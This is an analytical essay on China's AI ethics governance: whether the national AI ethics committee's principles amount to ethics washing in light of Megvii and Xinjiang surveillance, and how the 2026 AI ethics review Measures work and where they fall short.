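| New legislation as a remedy | 69 |
| Ethical principles as a remedy | 52 |
| Google as an example of unethical AI | 41 |
| Facebook as an example | 32 |
| ByteDance, the most-cited Chinese company | 8 |

Scholars clearly care about privacy, contrary to what Li had said about Chinese people in general. When they discussed equality, they wrote most often about shopping platforms that charge customers different prices for the same product, and they mentioned racist or sexist AI only in passing. Zhu found "very limited discussion" of systems that the government itself had started, such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu leaves open whether authors avoid domestic scandals or journals filter them out. The search term may have missed articles that use the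 word "governance" instead of "ethics", but it's hard to see why that would exclude articles about the police in particular.

More of these scholars wanted binding law than wanted further principles, so the complaint about soft rules comes from within China as well as from abroad.

### Testing the charge

Whether this amounts to ethics washing depends on the definition. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) describes governments and companies that offer ethics as an "easy" or "soft" substitute for law. This version of the charge is fairly weak against Chinese technology companies in general, because the 2017 plan had already promised AI laws and the companies' pledges did not keep regulators away. The charge is stronger in the case of the police. The new data rules left them largely free, and the Principles, which carry no penalties, did not fill the gap.

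Wagner also lists what a serious ethical commitment needs, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when ethics and law conflict. The committee collected suggestions from outside but set up no independent oversight. It told developers to obey both the law and ethical standards, but did not explain what they should do if the police lawfully order a product that sorts people by ethnicity, which was probably the most important question for a company like Megvii.

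Yang and Du (2025), two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, give a stricter definition in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance*. They define ethics washing as having two elements, a hypocritical motive and a false result. Someone takes a step that does not solve an ethical problem, then uses misleading information to make it look as if it did. They observe that many technology companies have set up ethics committees, that little is known about how these work, and that people fear some are only for show. Most of the examples they name are Western, including Google, Microsoft and the European Union's AI guidelines, which fits the pattern Zhu found.

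The evidence partly meets the second element. Megvii's prospectus gave a false picture of who sat on its ethics committee, and people who read the fairness principle as a description of Chinese practice would be badly mistaken about Xinjiang. The evidence does not establish motive. Yin may have hoped to improve the company from within. Megvii may have wanted to refuse police work but not dared to, since, as MERICS notes, companies have little power to resist the party-state and good financial reasons to supply it. The academics on the committee had no authority over the police and may have written what they believed. Each of these explanations would produce the same gap between words and conduct as deliberate deceit. Telling them apart would require internal records, such as minutes in which executives discuss an ethics code as a way to calm investors, and nobody has produced any for Megvii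 or the committee.

Defenders can also point out that the gap exists elsewhere. Daly, one of the critics, agrees, and Wagner's main corporate example is Google DeepMind, whose ethics team spoke of the company's high standards while it avoided responsibility for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people. China's Foreign Ministry made a broader claim in a statement to the American broadcaster CNBC about IPVM's findings. It claimed that China's use of facial recognition goes no further than that of America and Europe and does not target any ethnic group. The test report is evidence against the claim about ethnic targeting. Police in Western countries have misused facial recognition too, but GISWatch and Human Rights Watch both describe its use in Xinjiang as part of a campaign of mass detention, which the DeepMind scandal does not closely resemble.

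In July 2020, two months after Washington had added more Chinese companies to its list, the committee's chair, Xue Lan, told a conference in Shanghai that data governance was "a major challenge" and that the rules on who owns data and how it may be used still needed work. *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions*, by Hu and Xue, reported the remarks. They count against the idea that Xue Lan wanted ethics instead of law, but he was speaking about AI and information platforms, and neither remark concerns the police.

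Better rules would not necessarily close the gap either. Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021), in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, use the term "law washing" for cases in which binding rules do not by themselves prevent unethical uses of AI. Their example is the American executive order of 2019, a binding order that served a policy of deregulation. A Chinese law that covered shops and apps but not police cameras would be open to the same criticism.

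## The rules that followed

Chinese regulators issued a good deal of binding law on AI after 2019. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Matt Sheehan (2022), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urged outsiders to take the new rules seriously. He granted that China's record of mass surveillance made it tempting to see them as "little more than a fig leaf", but argued that people who dismissed them for that reason would miss changes in how Chinese companies had to build and run their products.

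Most of Sheehan's evidence came from bodies other than the committee. The Cyberspace Administration was writing rules for online algorithms, starting in August 2021 with a draft on software that chooses what people see in news apps and video feeds. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was testing and certifying "trustworthy" systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology, to which the committee belongs, was publishing ethical guidelines and relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves.

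Sheehan judged the science ministry's approach the lightest of the three, and "quite out of step" with a government that was becoming more hands-on with technology companies. Sheehan (2023) added, in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, that the ministry had not co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or on AI-generated images, audio and video. So the reply to the "fig leaf" charge mainly defends the Cyberspace Administration's rules and gives the committee little credit.

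### Did soft law lead to hard law?

Two Chinese legal scholars, Shen and Liu, give the committee a larger role. Their paper *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* describes a shift from soft law to hard law, in which the 2019 Principles established the "basic ethical framework". In their account, companies may adopt soft law voluntarily, write it into contracts, or follow it under pressure from the public and competitors, while legislators have time to learn how the technology works. Hard law came in 2021 with the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, under which offenders can face damages, administrative penalties or criminal charges.

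The authors have firsthand knowledge of the process, since they researched AI legislation for the science ministry and facial recognition rules for the national legislature. But the dates in their chapter fit the story only loosely. China passed its Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and its E-Commerce Law, which restricts how online shops use customers' profiles, in 2018, both before the committee existed.

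In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains the rules without mentioning the committee's documents. According to Zhang, regulators waited for a technology to cause visible trouble and then wrote a rule for it. They regulated recommendation algorithms and fabricated media in 2022, generative AI in 2023, the labelling of AI-generated content in 2025, and chatbots that imitate human companions in 2026. A comprehensive AI law was still to come.

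This sounds much like the agile governance the committee recommended in 2019, as a defender could fairly point out. But some of the regulators' concerns are older than the committee. Sheehan traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" to the party's 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps, which the party feared were weakening its control over public debate. The protections for delivery workers in the same rules followed an outcry over algorithms that pushed couriers to work dangerously fast.

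### The ethics rules from 2022 to 2026

If the committee influenced any binding rules, the most likely are those on research ethics, which began in the same ministry. In March 2022 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, which listed AI, the life sciences and medicine as areas of particular concern. The science ministry had published a draft in July 2021, two months before the 2021 Norms, so the published Norms cannot have prompted it, although the 2019 Principles might have.

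Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun observed in October 2023 that the science-ethics rules issued since 2019 had been mostly broad guidance, with little workable detail. That month, the science ministry and nine other bodies issued *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which supplied the detail. The measures required organisations doing ethically sensitive research in fields such as AI and medicine to set up an ethics review committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organisation. Decisions needed the support of two thirds of the members present. For the riskiest projects, a separate panel of experts had to check the committee's opinion.

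In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and ten other bodies released a draft specifically for AI, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The final version, the 2026 Measures, is dated 20 March 2026, and the ministry announced it on 3 April. Sheehan had suggested in 2022 that this ministry might take the lead once AI regulation moved beyond the internet, and it now leads on AI ethics. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the science ministry remains the overall coordinator, while the industry ministry and other authorities implement and supervise the AI rules.

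After the public consultation, the drafters tightened parts of the text. They added privacy to the review criteria, gave human well-being its own heading, and barred outside reviewers from re-examining projects they had already reviewed. But they also narrowed the risk assessment, which matters for surveillance. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final text mentions only its expected application. A company selling face recognition could therefore complete an application without considering how customers might use the product beyond its stated purpose.

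### How a review works

The Measures apply to AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* sets out the procedure:

1. The head of a project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application covers the algorithm, the sources of data, the expected users, the ethical risks and a plan for emergencies.
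2. At least five committee members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Two members are enough for a project with no more than everyday risks.
3. Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, the members approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and a second review. (Geopolitechs translates this last option as "approval after modification", which is too generous.) The applicant has three working days to appeal to the same body.
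4. If the project is of a kind on a special list, a provincial authority or a ministry organises a panel of experts to check the first opinion, again within 30 days. The committee then decides in the light of the panel's view.
5. The committee generally checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months if they are on the list. It can suspend or end them.

The list has three entries: systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness"; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

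Geopolitechs describes in-house committees as compulsory for every university, research institute and company that develops AI. That seems too broad. Article 9 refers to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only where the research is ethically sensitive, and the Measures include provisions for organisations without one.

The Measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 32, regulators investigate violations and punish them using the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules. This goes further than the Norms did, but a regulator still has to find a provision in one of those laws that fits the offence. That should be easy if a company has leaked personal data, but may be harder if it has carried out a careless review.

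Ethics review may have more force when a company files its algorithm with the government. Geopolitechs reports that companies must include proof of ethics review in the filing. The Measures do not contain this requirement, so it presumably comes from other rules or official practice. If officials apply it consistently, a company that skips the review could have trouble launching its service, which would probably worry it more than a fine.

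### The committee's influence on the Measures

Reviewers have to consider six matters under Article 15 of the Measures, and five of them correspond to basic requirements in the 2021 Norms.

| Basic requirement, 2021 Norms | Review criterion, 2026 Measures | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks |
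| Fairness and justice | Fairness and justice | Choice of training data, steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" |
| Privacy and security | Privacy protection | Safeguards when collecting, storing and using data |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness, users' ability to intervene, emergency plans |
| Accountability | Accountability and traceability | Logs of data and models, qualifications of staff |
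| Ethical literacy | None | Not a review matter |
| None | Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks |

Even the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because Article 12 of the Norms had already called for transparency and explainability from developers, and ethics education was moved to a chapter of the Measures on courses and public campaigns. The larger loss is the right to stop an AI system at any time. Reviewers instead ask whether users can control and intervene in the system's basic operation.

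Such a match is weak evidence of influence, because fairness, privacy and accountability appear in AI principles all over the world. The wording is better evidence. Article 3 of the Measures has seven principles, and the first five repeat the 2023 list for science in general. The drafters added two more, on protecting privacy and security and on ensuring controllability and trustworthiness. In Chinese, these two are identical to the committee's headings in the Norms and appear in the same order. Article 1 of the Measures also includes the aim of promoting "fairness, justice, harmony, safety", the same four words in the same order as in the first article of the Norms. The committee has favoured the word "harmony" since 2019, and it does not appear in the statement of purpose in the 2023 rules.

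The drafters therefore probably worked from the Norms, or something derived from them, but they did not cite the Norms. Article 1 lists the Measures' bases as the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, the 2022 opinions, the 2023 rules, and other relevant laws and provisions. The industry ministry's official explanation gives a similar history, adding a party meeting in July 2024, and does not mention the committee. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, an expert on the industry, likewise called the Measures an extension of the country's framework for science ethics.

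Chinese officials also use many of the same phrases. Xi Jinping called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in October 2018, before the committee existed, so the drafters could have found some of the wording elsewhere. Shared wording is also weak evidence of who thought of making reviews compulsory. In the Norms, the committee did ask for stronger ethics review in data collection and algorithm development, but the science ministry had proposed internal review committees two months earlier.

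A record of committee members helping to write the later rules would be direct evidence of the committee's influence, but the industry ministry did not name the drafters in its explanation. In an interview published by Tsinghua University, Xue Lan, the committee's chair, said that the Norms gave companies a fairly clear standard and government departments a useful guideline. His comment shows what he hoped for, but not how officials used the Norms. Sheehan's 2023 study lists Xue among the notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance, and finds that provisions in the regulations often go back to the work of academics and think tanks. The committee could plausibly have had this kind of influence, but Sheehan has firmer evidence for Tencent. The company popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and regulators adopted it.

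The AI subcommittee of a separate body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, may have had as much say in the rules. It wrote a guideline on brain-computer interfaces that the science ministry published in February 2024. The guideline is for reference only, so the government was still issuing soft law after it had made ethics review compulsory. In July 2025 the ministry released ethical guidance on automated driving, and Wang and Liu (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quoted a member of the subcommittee, Gong Ke, on the need to consider the public's values.

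### What critics can still object to

The most obvious weakness is that companies largely review themselves. They pay for their own ethics committees, and organisations commission the service centres that judge their projects. Some safeguards exist: organisations must ensure that their committees can work independently, and the 2023 rules require outside members and the management of conflicts of interest. The Measures also fill one of the gaps that Mittelstadt found between AI and medicine. But only the applicant can appeal against a decision. People whom a system might harm can report a violation but have no right to challenge an approval.

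Expert re-examination is the main outside check, and Article 26 allows exceptions to it. Projects may not need it if they already go through registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. The industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and it is reasonable not to make them prove the same thing twice. But the exception could be very wide. Sheehan reports that the algorithm registry covers systems with "public opinion properties" or the ability to mobilise society, which almost matches the second entry on the re-examination list. Many of those systems might therefore go only through the Cyberspace Administration's process, which has controlling information as a central aim.

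That entry also supports the complaint that the rules are state-centric. The drafters put the capacity to influence public opinion on the same short list as threats to life and health, without limiting it to deception or manipulation, so an app that helped people organise a lawful protest could fall under it. Algorithms that sway public opinion can still harm the public, and other governments worry about them too. The 2023 rules already treated such systems as high-risk.

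The Measures do even less about police surveillance. They name universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies as responsible for reviews, but not the police. The Ministry of Public Security was not among the bodies behind the 2025 draft either. A security body can help issue such rules, as a committee of the Central Military Commission did in 2023.

The Measures cover research and development that raises ethical risks at any enterprise, including a company that develops software for the police. If Megvii built a "Uyghur alert" today, its reviewers would have to ask whether the company had taken steps to prevent discrimination, and an honest committee could hardly approve the software. But the reviewers would work for Megvii or for a centre it had hired. The software would probably also escape expert re-examination, because a system that alerts an officer and leaves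 the decision to him or her does not clearly fit any of the three entries on the list. Once the police had bought the product, a person it flagged would have no way to object under the Measures.

### The first months

The Measures took effect immediately, but many of the institutions they depend on were still at an early stage. On 9 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the industry ministry's pilot programme was to begin in the provinces and cities that already host national pilot zones for the AI industry. Officials there are to refine local review rules, help organisations set up committees, explore creating service centres, and develop technical standards from the experience of real reviews. The ministry also wants a national network to monitor ethical risks.

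It is unclear whether any committee has refused a project under the Measures, or whether regulators have punished anyone for avoiding a review. Committees must report each year through a national registration platform, but the Measures do not require them to publish their decisions. A company could therefore reject harmful projects or approve every project without the public finding out.
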